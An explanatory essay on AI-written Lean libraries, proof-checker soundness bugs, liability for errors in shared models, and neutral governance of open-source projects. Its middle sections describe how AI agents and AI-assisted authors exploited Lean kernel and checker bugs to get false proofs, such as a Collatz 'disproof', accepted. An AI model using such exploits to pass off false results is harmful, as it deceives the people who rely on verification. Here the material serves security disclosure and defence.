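AutoIP proposes that people read every definition and theorem statement but no proofs. By November 2026, its team had read all 22 definitions that construct something new and 25 of the 51 theorems stated in the library itself. AI had reviewed the rest.

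Their software records who approved each statement. The approval expires if the statement or any definition it depends on changes, but not if only the proof changes. If a library of physical models used the same method and someone corrected the figure for a pump's flow, everyone who had approved a statement based on the old figure would have to review it again. Replacing a proof with a shorter one would require no human review.

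In July 2026, Buzzard received an AI-written Lean file of 1,076 lines with a counterexample to a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. He confirmed what the file proved in less than five minutes because the theorem used only concepts already in Mathlib. If the AI had invented its own definitions, he would have had to check those too. Using Mathlib's definitions reduces human review but doesn't make it unnecessary, because the quick check depended on other people's careful work on those definitions.

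### Libraries that AI writes

AI-written material can also go into a separate repository, so that it doesn't take up Mathlib reviewers' time. In late 2025 Morrison and Commelin drafted a proposal for a repository called "merely true", whose only standard would be that the proofs compile. A program would merge contributions without human review. Contributors would need an account traceable to a real person or organisation, and persistent vandals would face increasingly long suspensions. Whenever Lean and Mathlib moved to a new version, the maintainers would save a copy of the repository, then delete every file that no longer worked. AI agents could then repair the deleted files and put them back.

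With deletion, the library would need very little upkeep, but thequantummilkman worried that large parts of it would regularly disappear, and preferred to leave gaps where proofs had broken. Morrison and Commelin had not launched the repository by February 2026. Two existing libraries are a little more selective. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* accepts independent projects after automatic checks and an AI assessment. AINTLIB, a number theory library, has AI reviewers and allows unfinished proofs, which a group of Claude agents continually tidies up.

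Tau Ceti is the most ambitious of these libraries. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are helping to set it up. People write and review its roadmaps, which set out the mathematics it should cover. AI agents then write the definitions and proofs in pull requests of at most 3,000 added lines. AI reviewers judge each pull request against human-written criteria, including whether any statements are empty or don't mean what they should. A person who spots a mistake can report it but leaves the correction to AI.

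The library's output is large, but its exact size doesn't seem to be public. A pull request merged on 9 October 2026 was number 13,805. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so this is an upper limit on how many pull requests the project had received by then. That pull request added the Moore–Penrose inverse, which finds the best approximate solution to equations that have no exact one. Much of the contribution came from an existing project at the software company Kitware. The merged version works only in finite-dimensional spaces, so AutoIP, which needed the infinite-dimensional case, had to build its own.

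Tau Ceti's organisers admit that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They hope to establish trust by using them to prove further theorems, since a wrong definition should eventually cause problems. They are also developing ways to test their AI reviewers, but there don't seem to be any published results on how often those reviewers approve something they shouldn't.

Funding for reviews is also uncertain. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, but the organisers wrote that they had no real budget for reviews and want the largest contributors to pay for them. This would give the companies that create the reviewing work a reason to consider its cost, which Mathlib's rules can't do.

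### Whether careful curation will still matter

In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked Mathlib's community what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained its own version of the library, with proofs perhaps ten times too long. Buzzard had no coherent argument against the idea. Mathlib grows too slowly even to state many problems that researchers care about, and AI might be able to state them sooner.

Several people replied that the mess would grow. If AI writes ten times too much at every level, a theory with three levels could be 1,000 times too long. Companies might keep private versions, and volunteers might lose interest in tidying up something an AI had already proved. Buzzard thought people could easily check the important definitions, but Chris Henson, who works mostly on computer science, had found that this took a lot of time.

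That October, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger case for curation, arguing that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. In February the company Math, Inc. had used AI to formalize sphere-packing results that another team was already working on. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, then decided it was easier to throw it away and do the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues also expect little further use of the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since nobody had seriously doubted the theorem.

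These authors have spent years on carefully curated libraries, so they may overvalue them. But they don't oppose AI, and two of them, Morrison and Commelin, proposed the least curated library of all.

The disagreement depends partly on how much it costs to have AI repair a bad design. AutoIP's agents had defined the Moore–Penrose inverse so awkwardly that every later use needed extra work, and they needed several hours of computing to fix this throughout the library. That costs little compared with a mathematician's time, and future models will probably do it faster. But someone first had to notice that the definition was poor. As AI improves, people will probably spend much less time polishing proofs, while choosing and checking definitions will remain worth paying for.

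### Models of physical systems

Tau Ceti's way of building trust would work less well for models of physical systems. In mathematics, a wrong definition often makes a well-known theorem impossible to prove, which alerts people to the mistake. A wrong figure for a pump's flow contradicts nothing else in the library, so AI agents could prove 1,000 theorems about the tank without finding the error.

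*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes Physlib, a shared Lean library for physics, whose core emphasizes review and documentation of what its contents mean physically. For a pump model, such documentation would include the source of the flow figure and the conditions under which it holds. An AI reviewer could compare the figure with the manufacturer's data sheet, or point out that the model ignores rain. But it would need a measurement to discover that the data sheet is wrong or that an engineer has installed a different pump.

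AutoIP's requirement for examples could be adapted to physical models. A contributor would have to supply a record of a real tank's behaviour, and the library would reject the model if its assumptions contradicted the record. For example, if a model assumed that a pump delivers at most 3 litres a second, a record of it delivering 3.4 would expose the error. The check would miss that error if the pump exceeded the limit only in hot weather and all the records came from winter.

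Physical tests are also much harder to speed up than proofs. If AI agents submitted 1,000 pump models a week and each took a day of an engineer's time to test, the library would need 200 engineers to keep up. It could instead publish most models as untested and bar safety cases from relying on them until someone had paid for a test. The company that wants to use a model is the obvious one to pay, but it would also benefit from a favourable result, so the library should choose the tester.

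## Who answers for an error in a shared model

Some wrong models will get past every reviewer and end up in products. If one of them causes damage, who answers for it depends largely on where the mistake was. A kernel developer, a mathematician and an engineer with a flow meter can each find errors that the other two would miss.

### Errors in the checker, the statement and the model

A faulty checker can accept an invalid proof. Specialists in proof assistants find such faults, and AI agents now do too. Other users can protect themselves by running the proof through a second checker, even if they don't understand the fault.

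A second checker doesn't help if the proof is valid but the statement is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made this mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version instead required that subtracting the even number from the sum of the two primes give 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but trying the number 20 exposed the mistake. Readers who know the subject can run such tests, though according to Xena nobody had yet done so systematically for the Lean code that OpenAI released in October.

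The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. In such a case the formal theorem can still hold, but the computer check does not show that the written argument is correct.

Some failures occur in code that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes an AI agent that ran more than 105 million tests on a verified compression program and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent found two bugs, one in an unverified part that reads archive files and the other in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on.

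Finally, a model can be consistent and still misdescribe the world. Coopersmith (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, pointed out that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018, because processors did not behave as the models assumed. Only someone who tests the real system can find an error like that.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

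The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1 fixes a different kernel bug |
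| 25 July | Kumar publishes the false disproof |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of a falsehood and reports the bug; a fix follows within an hour, and Lean 4.32.2 carries it |
| 1 August | Leonardo de Moura publishes an account of what happened |
| 10 August | Lean 4.33.0 makes 12 kernel changes, including the earlier fixes |
| 21 August | Lean 4.33.1 fixes more bugs |
| 15 October | De Moura announces that Lean now comes with four additional kernels |

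*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the kernel accepted the proof. Lean users can define new kinds of data, and when one definition contains another, the kernel generates a simpler helper definition. If the inner definition had a parameter that its data did not use, the helper omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof had a malformed expression in such a parameter. The proof had to send the definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal route would have caught the problem.

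Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different fault. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't confirm that the record was of the right kind, so it accepted the malformed expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported this fault, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

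Users could learn about the problem from the release notes, the community's chat and social media. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), stated that a malicious program could get any theorem accepted, and advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. On 2 August a security researcher sent a warning to a wider mailing list. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, told organisations to recheck their existing proofs, and criticised Lean for having no security policy and no private channel for reporting bugs. He also wrote that no stable release had the fix, although version 4.32.2 did. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists as affected only versions before 4.32.2 and early test versions of 4.33.

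A company that read only Brossard's warning might have waited for a release that was already available. A library whose models support safety cases would need one official place for warnings and, ideally, a list of the people who have to read them.

### The bugs that followed

The bug fixed on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious. For untrusted proofs, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The Collatz bug affected comparator, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug Hulin found did not.

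Of the 12 kernel changes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), five fixed known soundness bugs, which let someone prove a falsehood. Two of these could get past comparator. Most of the other changes made the kernel stricter as a precaution.

OpenAI's internal models then found another way to get a false proof past the kernel. To save time, the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal, even where its own direct comparison would have failed. An OpenAI agent used this to build two false proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that nanoda rejected both but accepted a false proof based on another bug fixed in the same release.

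Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a later problem outside the kernel. Lean's logic and its compiled code returned different results when extracting a piece of text at an enormous position, and this contradiction could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had to include a declaration that it relied on the compiler, so a careful reader could spot it. Lean's developers fixed a memory problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

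Errors in a checker are fairly easy to fix once somebody has found them. On Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib. Proofs that didn't exploit the error will nearly always pass again, and nobody has to change physical equipment, such as a pump.

### Why a second checker was not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one checker. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance of fooling two checkers is 1 per cent, and the chance of fooling five is one in 100,000. De Moura is somewhat reassured that the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs.

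But different checkers often have related flaws. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Someone who knows about an old fault in one checker can also write a proof that exploits it, so every checker has to be up to date.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more critical of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed, and he compared using them to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Three weeks later, nanoda rejected OpenAI's two false proofs, which partly answers his objection, though those proofs came from a deliberate search for bugs.

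The Lean FRO promised in its September roadmap to make outside checking routine for every user, and it has already delivered much of this. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that one command now rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of the four, called con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, and con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce the risk from this reliance, the developers translated con-leche into Rust as a second kernel.

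In late November the Arena was testing 36 checkers, some of which were versions of the same checker. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but nine other checkers accepted at least one. Adding checkers at random is therefore less useful than choosing a few good ones that share little code.

Two people who work with formal methods have bet $256 on whether the problem will get worse. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one expects that within a year a false, AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The other thinks experts have too many ways to inspect a suspicious proof for that to happen. Both want funders to pay the people who maintain and verify kernels.

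### What the licences disclaim

Users have no obvious right to compensation for an error in a shared model. Lean and Mathlib use the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides no warranty and makes users responsible for deciding whether the files are suitable. The Modelica library's BSD licence has a similar disclaimer. In the standard notice for its databases, NIST promises best efforts and sound scientific judgement but accepts no liability for errors or omissions.

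The Apache licence lets someone sell a warranty, but only on their own behalf, and they must protect the other contributors against any resulting claims. A company could therefore certify a library's pump models without exposing the volunteers who wrote them.

A disclaimer is most effective against people who accepted it. The neighbours of a flooded factory, for example, never downloaded the library, so whether they can claim depends mainly on the law.

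### European rules for products and stewards

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain damage from defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless, and a contract can't remove that liability. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly counts software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its role in the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

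The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in it, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. The directive's introduction also excludes pure information, including "the mere source code of software". Courts will have to decide where the line is, but a formal model that only helps an engineer write a proof might count as information, while one that runs inside a controller looks more like software.

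The exemption could affect how a library raises money. A steward that sells certified copies of its models is probably engaged in a commercial activity, so it could be liable as the manufacturer of a component. Its prices would then have to cover claims as well as reviewers' salaries.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a security law the EU adopted in 2024, defines an open-source software steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use. This definition can include a foundation but not an informal group of volunteers.

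Stewards must have a documented security policy, encourage people to report vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that they take part in development, they must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the article on stewards applies from 11 December 2027. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules, which makes their duties much lighter than a manufacturer's.

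### Charts and mushrooms in American courts

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive or the steward category. Product liability there is mostly state law, and courts have had to decide whether published information is a product.

Courts have been strict about aviation charts. In Saloomey v. Jeppesen (1983), a chart wrongly showed that an airport had a full instrument landing system. An aircraft crashed, and a federal appeals court treated the mass-produced chart as a defective product. Two years later, in Brocklesby v. United States, another court held the same publisher liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure. On that reasoning, a company that sold models containing a wrong NIST value might not avoid liability by showing that the error came from NIST.

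Book publishers have fared better. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, because people use both directly as tools, and suggested that software might belong in the same category. A formal model that feeds numbers into a controller seems closer to the chart than to the mushroom book.

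Publishing a correction can also shift responsibility. In a 1971 case, a ship using an outdated chart struck a gas pipeline with its anchor. The court held that the government's duty ended once it had announced the correction and shipowners had reasonable time to receive it. That is another reason for a library to have an official place for warnings.

### A pump with the wrong friction

Suppose a European company sells a controller for the water tank described earlier. It takes the maximum flow from a shared model of the pump and its pipe, in which friction uses up the pump's pressure p:

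p = k·q², so q = √(p/k)

Here q is the flow in litres a second and k is the friction constant. The pump produces 180 kilopascals and k is 20 in the library, so the calculated flow is √9, or 3 litres a second. Engineers use two friction factors for pipes, the Darcy factor and the Fanning factor, and the Darcy factor is four times the Fanning factor. A contributor has put a Darcy value into a formula meant for Fanning values, so k should be 5 and the real flow is √36, or 6 litres a second.

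The safety proof passes every checker. One evening the level reads 949 litres, so the drain stays shut, and ten seconds later the pump has overfilled the 1,000-litre tank. The drain then opens but removes only 5 litres a second. Over the next ten hours, 36,000 litres flood the factory's stockroom and a neighbour's home, and the neighbour slips and breaks a hip.

The volunteer maintainers would probably owe nothing. The directive exempts their work, and to win a negligence claim the neighbour would have to prove that the maintainers owed a duty of care and breached it. Their position would be weaker if they had known about the error for months and warned nobody. In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields unpaid volunteers at nonprofits from claims for ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence, and it doesn't protect the nonprofit itself.

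A steward that gives the library away would normally be exempt from the directive too. Its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act would be little help to the neighbour, since a wrong friction constant is not obviously a weakness that an attacker can exploit. But if the steward had sold the company a certified copy of the model, the neighbour might be able to claim against the steward as well.

The company that made the controller would owe the neighbour compensation for the injury and the damage to the home. Trusting the library in good faith would not be a defence. In many member states, the company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but a test with a bucket and a stopwatch would have revealed it. The proof might help the neighbour's lawyer, because the assumption that failed is written in it. The directive doesn't cover property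 used only for business, so the factory would have to claim for its stock under its contract with the company or other national law.

The company's insurer would owe whatever the policy covers, unless the company hid a known fault. For example, if the claim comes to €300,000 and the company bears the first €20,000 (both figures are invented), the insurer pays €280,000. The insurer could then try to recover the money from anyone else who was liable. A firm that had certified the model would be a better target than volunteers. At renewal, the insurer might demand a flow test on every installation.

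### Whether liability would improve the library

The case for liability is that people take more care when they pay for their mistakes. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the pump example, that is the company, which knew which pump it was using and could have measured the flow in a minute. To catch the error, a maintainer reviewing the file would have had to notice the confusion between Darcy and Fanning values or test pumps in users' factories.

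Making maintainers pay for errors would probably drive many of them away. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one review in 10,000 led to a €1 million claim. The expected cost would be €100 per review, so someone who did three a week would bear about €15,600 a year for unpaid work. The most careful reviewers might leave first, since they would understand the risk best. Fear of claims could also make projects less open. Lean's developers published a list of kernel fixes and identified which ones were soundness bugs, and a lawyer might have advised them to be vaguer.

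Their quick response shows that concern for a project's reputation can be enough to get a serious fault fixed. But a wrong constant in a pump model attracts far less attention than a false disproof of a famous conjecture. Volunteers may leave it uncorrected for years, so somebody needs a financial reason to check it.

The European arrangement seems sensible because it gives the manufacturer that reason and mostly spares the volunteers. But after the flood, the company could still correct k in its own copy and tell nobody, leaving other users with the old value. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, but that duty may not extend to friction constants. An insurer that covers several of the library's users would have good reason to require them to report such errors.

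## Neutral governance and control by a single funder

A company that pays for most of a library's reviewing may be able to block a correction that would embarrass it. Neutral governance means rules under which no single funder, vendor or employer can decide a library's direction.

| Case | Who pays | Who accepts changes | Who holds the name and copyright | If the main payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
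| NIST | US government, plus some fees | NIST's evaluators and editors | US government | Updates to the atomic data stopped in 2025, and the staff moved to a university |
| Modelica | Members' employers, universities, grants | Members of the library project | The association | No single main payer; the library would lose some engineers |
| Rocq | Mainly Inria | A core team that picks its own members | Copyright: Inria, CNRS and contributors | Most paid developers would need new employers |
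| Isabelle | Universities and volunteers | About 15 maintainers, and the archive's editors | Copyright: Cambridge, Munich and contributors | Munich withdrew resources; releases continued |
| seL4 | Members and project sponsors | Technical steering committee | Name: an arm of the Linux Foundation; copyright: several owners | CSIRO left in 2021, and a university rescued the team |
| CompCert | French public employers and AbsInt's customers | Leroy and the other main developers | Copyright: Inria and AbsInt | AbsInt would have to find new experts |
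| Lean FRO | Philanthropists and companies | Its staff | Name: Lean FRO; copyright: contributors or their employers | Engineers would lose their jobs |
| Mathlib Initiative | Alex Gerko | Mathlib's volunteer maintainers | Copyright: contributors | Volunteers would have less help with reviews |
| ARIA's toolkit | British government | The funded teams | Probably the teams, under open licences | Funding ends in 2027, with no successor named |

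Where the table lists only copyright, the owner of the name is unclear. Major backers have already withdrawn from NIST's atomic data, Isabelle and seL4.

### Ways to control a library

Suppose a pump manufacturer pays for most of a library, and a reviewer wants to correct the maximum flow of the manufacturer's best-selling pump from 3 litres a second to 7. The manufacturer could stop paying for pump tests. If it employs the reviewer, it could give her other work. If it controls the online repository that holds the library's files, it could take away her right to accept changes. She could still publish a corrected copy, but if the manufacturer owns the trademark, it could stop her from using the library's name. It could also put later versions under a licence that bars competitors from using them.

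For that last step, the manufacturer might not need to own the copyright. Permissive licences, such as those of Lean and the Modelica library, let anyone combine the files with new work licensed on stricter terms. The old versions stay free, but most users will probably move to the next version released under the original name and in the original repository. The seL4 kernel is licensed under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the same rights. Changing that licence would require the consent of the copyright holders. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Key Principles*, these originally included CSIRO and the defence company General Dynamics.

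A foundation can take control of a library's name, repository and choice of licence away from a single company. The Modelica Association, for example, owns its library and trademarks. Dissolving the association takes a two-thirds vote at each of two consecutive assemblies, and any remaining money goes to similar nonprofits.

Trademark control is especially useful when a product comes with proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Trademark Guidelines* require that "seL4" refer to the official code and proofs, and that claims about verification be accurate. A supplier therefore can't change the kernel, skip the proofs and sell the result as seL4. The Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists Heiser, Andronick and Klein as the committee that proposes trademark rules and chooses endorsed service providers. Andronick and Klein also work at Proofcraft, which sells seL4 services.

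Foundations have much less influence over employment. The Lean FRO owns Lean's name, according to its *Lean Trademark Policy*, but Amazon employs Lean's chief architect, de Moura, and has made the FRO's largest donation. The FRO's website lists three directors: de Moura, Marblestone and Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University. The other two could therefore outvote Amazon's employee, and nothing suggests that Amazon has tried to steer the project against its users. But they couldn't stop Amazon from giving de Moura different work.

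Equal votes don't remove the influence of money either. Suppose a library pays four reviewers £100,000 each. One company contributes £240,000 and eight others contribute £20,000 each. If each company has one vote, the eight can outvote the large one on any decision. But if it left, they could afford only one full-time reviewer, so they might give in to it before a vote. With a limit of £100,000 per member, the library would lose at most one reviewer if a member left, but it would first have to raise the missing £140,000 elsewhere.

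### How Redis lost its outside contributors

Redis is a database that many websites use to fetch data quickly. The company behind it owned the trademark and employed three of the five maintainers, according to Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*. In 2018 the company had promised to keep Redis under the permissive BSD licence, but in March 2024 it switched to licences that stopped cloud companies from selling Redis as a service without an agreement. The company argued that cloud providers were profiting from its work while it struggled to pay for it, which is a free rider problem.

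Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted the people who made at least five commits:

| Period | Company employees | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the change | 6 people, 164 commits | 12 people, 319 commits |
| Six months after it | 7 people, 154 commits | None |

Employees had added more lines before the change, but a few very large commits inflated that figure.

Many of the outsiders moved to a fork, a separate project started from a copy of the Redis code. Six contributors from six companies, including Amazon, Google and Alibaba, launched it under the Linux Foundation eight days after the licence change. They called it Valkey because the company owned the name Redis, as Valkey's *History* explains. Foster counted 29 contributors from ten organisations in the fork's first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis before.

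Forks often fade quickly, but Valkey has not. Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, reports 865 pull requests to Valkey in 2025 and 537 to Redis. Percona, which contributes to Valkey, published the article on its website, but the totals come from public records. Redis added an open-source licence again in May 2025, though Visser leaves open whether Valkey was the reason. Foster also cites an analysis that found no sign that similar licence changes at several companies had improved their finances.

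Valkey still depends heavily on Amazon. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) counted 30 contributors from Amazon, far more than from any other company it could identify. Although the Linux Foundation can stop Amazon from changing the licence unilaterally, Amazon could still take those 30 people off the project.

### The dispute over Ruby's packages

The Ruby dispute was about access, and the licence never changed. Ruby programmers use two tools, RubyGems and Bundler, to download shared packages from the website RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, an American nonprofit, paid for the website and some of the maintainers' time. In September 2025 it removed several long-standing maintainers' access to the tools' repositories, and six maintainers eventually left.

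*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) gives the most detailed account from Ruby Central's side. schneems joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the removals. Two engineers, André Arko and Samuel Giddins, had announced that they were leaving paid roles at Ruby Central and were working on a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Arko had also offered to provide emergency cover, which cost Ruby Central $48,000 a year, in exchange for the website's access logs. Ruby Central objected that the logs contained personal data.

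Ruby Central wanted to end both engineers' access to the website's servers, but the same GitHub permissions controlled access to the servers and the tools, and Ruby Central's director of open source couldn't change those permissions. At the director's request, another maintainer removed three people's administrator rights on 10 September and restored those rights six days later. On 18 September, after a board decision, the director removed four people from the GitHub organisation. According to schneems, Ruby Central had meant to reduce their access, and removing them completely was a mistake.

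The maintainers called it a hostile takeover. In *The RubyGems.org takeover*, Brockmeier (2025) reports that Arko and Giddins had said they would continue maintaining the tools. Ruby Central had merged with the organisation that used to fund this work, but the merger agreement didn't give Ruby Central control of the tools. Arko said he had wanted only company-level data from the logs, not information about individuals.

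Arko also said he had heard directly that corporate sponsors had made his removal a condition of funding. Ruby Central had lost a $250,000 sponsorship that year, out of a planned budget of $1.4 million. Critics suspected pressure from another sponsor, Shopify, which makes software for online shops. One Ruby Central board member wrote that the board had a deadline to put controls in place "or lose the funding". Ruby Central's executive director denied that funding depended on the removals, and a former Shopify employee said two ex-colleagues had given assurances that the company made no such threat.

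Critics date the alleged funding offer to a conference in early September, but schneems quotes a message of 26 August in which the director was already planning to speed up Arko's removal. This is good evidence that the plan predated the alleged offer, though it doesn't settle whether a sponsor influenced the deadline.

Ruby Central said it had acted for security reasons, but Arko (2025) published an email of 30 September informing Ruby Central that he still had full access to its servers. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) admits that the organization had not changed the shared credentials. Ruby Central treated the access as a security incident, while Arko said he had acted to protect the service.

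In October the developers of the Ruby language took over the tools, and three of the former maintainers told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them. The six who left started a rival package server, gem.coop. During the dispute, maintainers had suggested that Ruby Central make its own copy of the tools. A copy was a poor substitute, though, because whoever kept the original repositories would keep most of the users.

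Being a nonprofit did not make Ruby Central neutral. According to Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025), anyone can apply to join its board, but it has never published the board's minutes. A formal library could avoid some of these problems by separating control of its servers from the right to accept changes, and by agreeing in advance how someone can lose either. schneems also recommends telling people what access they have lost, why, and whom they can ask about it.

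### What a single funder does well

A single funder can change course quickly, as ARIA did when it moved £18 million from specialised AI to its toolkit. The Modelica Association needs a two-thirds vote to spend its own money on a project. The vote requires at least five weeks' notice if held at an assembly, or two weeks' if held electronically.

A single organisation can also refuse a popular request, as the Lean FRO did with the debugger. In the same plan, it promised tests to show whether a change to Lean breaks other people's projects. If Lean had 20 member companies, each might have pushed for the feature its own product needed, and perhaps none would have paid for the tests.

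A single funder can sustain dull work for decades. NIST paid people to evaluate atomic spectra for about 120 years, which few committees of companies would have agreed to do. Control by one company doesn't necessarily slow a project down either. RedMonk found that Redis, still mostly the work of one company, had only slightly fewer commits than Valkey in most months. But a single funder also decides when the work stops, as happened with the evaluation of atomic spectra at NIST.

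### What neutrality offers and costs

Companies have little reason to improve a library that a competitor can later close to them. Neutral ownership reduces that risk, and Foster's figures suggest that it attracts a wider range of contributors. Amazon started OpenSearch, a fork of the search engine Elasticsearch, and owned it until handing it to the Linux Foundation. In the last year before the handover, Amazon's regular contributors added 63 per cent of the new lines, and regular contributors from elsewhere added 11 per cent. Valkey and OpenTofu, a fork of the cloud-management tool Terraform, both started under the Linux Foundation. Valkey drew contributors from ten organisations and OpenTofu from eleven. But these are only three forks, and companies may have chosen a foundation because they already wanted to cooperate.

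Neutrality costs money, as seL4's small members found when they had to pay the Linux Foundation as well. Neutral governance also works badly when few members vote. The Modelica Association needs only nine votes for a valid decision, and Dassault Systèmes and its employees have at least nine. If 17 members voted, those nine would win by voting together. The employees vote as individuals and may well disagree with one another, but giving each member one vote protects the library much better when turnout is high.

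A foundation's board members may also have little in common with the people who rely on its work. seL4's three founders hold three of the five board seats. A carmaker's representative and a representative of the ordinary paying members hold the other two. Each new premium member adds a seat. One more would leave the founders with half the votes, and a tied proposal fails under seL4 International's rules. Two more would put them in a minority. The founders' seats therefore make it harder for companies to buy control, but people who drive cars that run on seL4 have no vote.

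The Mathlib Initiative lets users make requests without paying, though they cannot overrule its staff. Anyone can add a request to its public task list, and in the discussion that Massot opened, Nash promised that the staff would consider every one.

### Whether users could continue a library themselves

An open licence lets users copy a library and continue it if its steward fails them. OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, is the best evidence that newcomers can do this. In the year before HashiCorp restricted Terraform's licence in August 2023, only two people outside HashiCorp made five or more commits to Terraform, 13 in total. Foster found that none of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before. Yet 31 people took part regularly in OpenTofu's first year, 19 of them from just three companies.

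Newcomers to a formal library would have some help that OpenTofu's developers lacked. The proof assistant would reject any proof they broke, and AI could probably repair many of those proofs. But the newcomers would still have to judge whether a changed definition described the real pump.

Few people may be able to make that judgement. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 770 contributors, of whom only 28 are maintainers who can accept changes. Others are surely able to judge changes, including the 32 reviewers who aren't maintainers. But Mathlib covers so many subjects that only one or two people may understand a particular part well enough to review it. If a company employed the only two experts on a model of a power grid, its customers could copy the files in minutes but could need years to train another expert.

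Anyone was allowed to continue seL4 when CSIRO withdrew, but the project survived because UNSW and Proofcraft employed people who understood its proofs. CompCert's commercial users would need permission as well as experts to continue it, and so would anyone who wanted to continue NIST's reference data.

A fork can even make users less safe. If a library's reviewers split between the two copies, reviews of both may take longer. Suppose one group corrects a pump's flow from 3 litres a second to 7 and the other doesn't. Proofs based on the old figure will still pass in the uncorrected copy, and most engineers will find that copy first if it kept the original name.

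Before relying on a library, a company could check who approved changes over the past year to the models it needs, and who employs those people. If they all work for the main funder, the company should budget for training its own reviewers.
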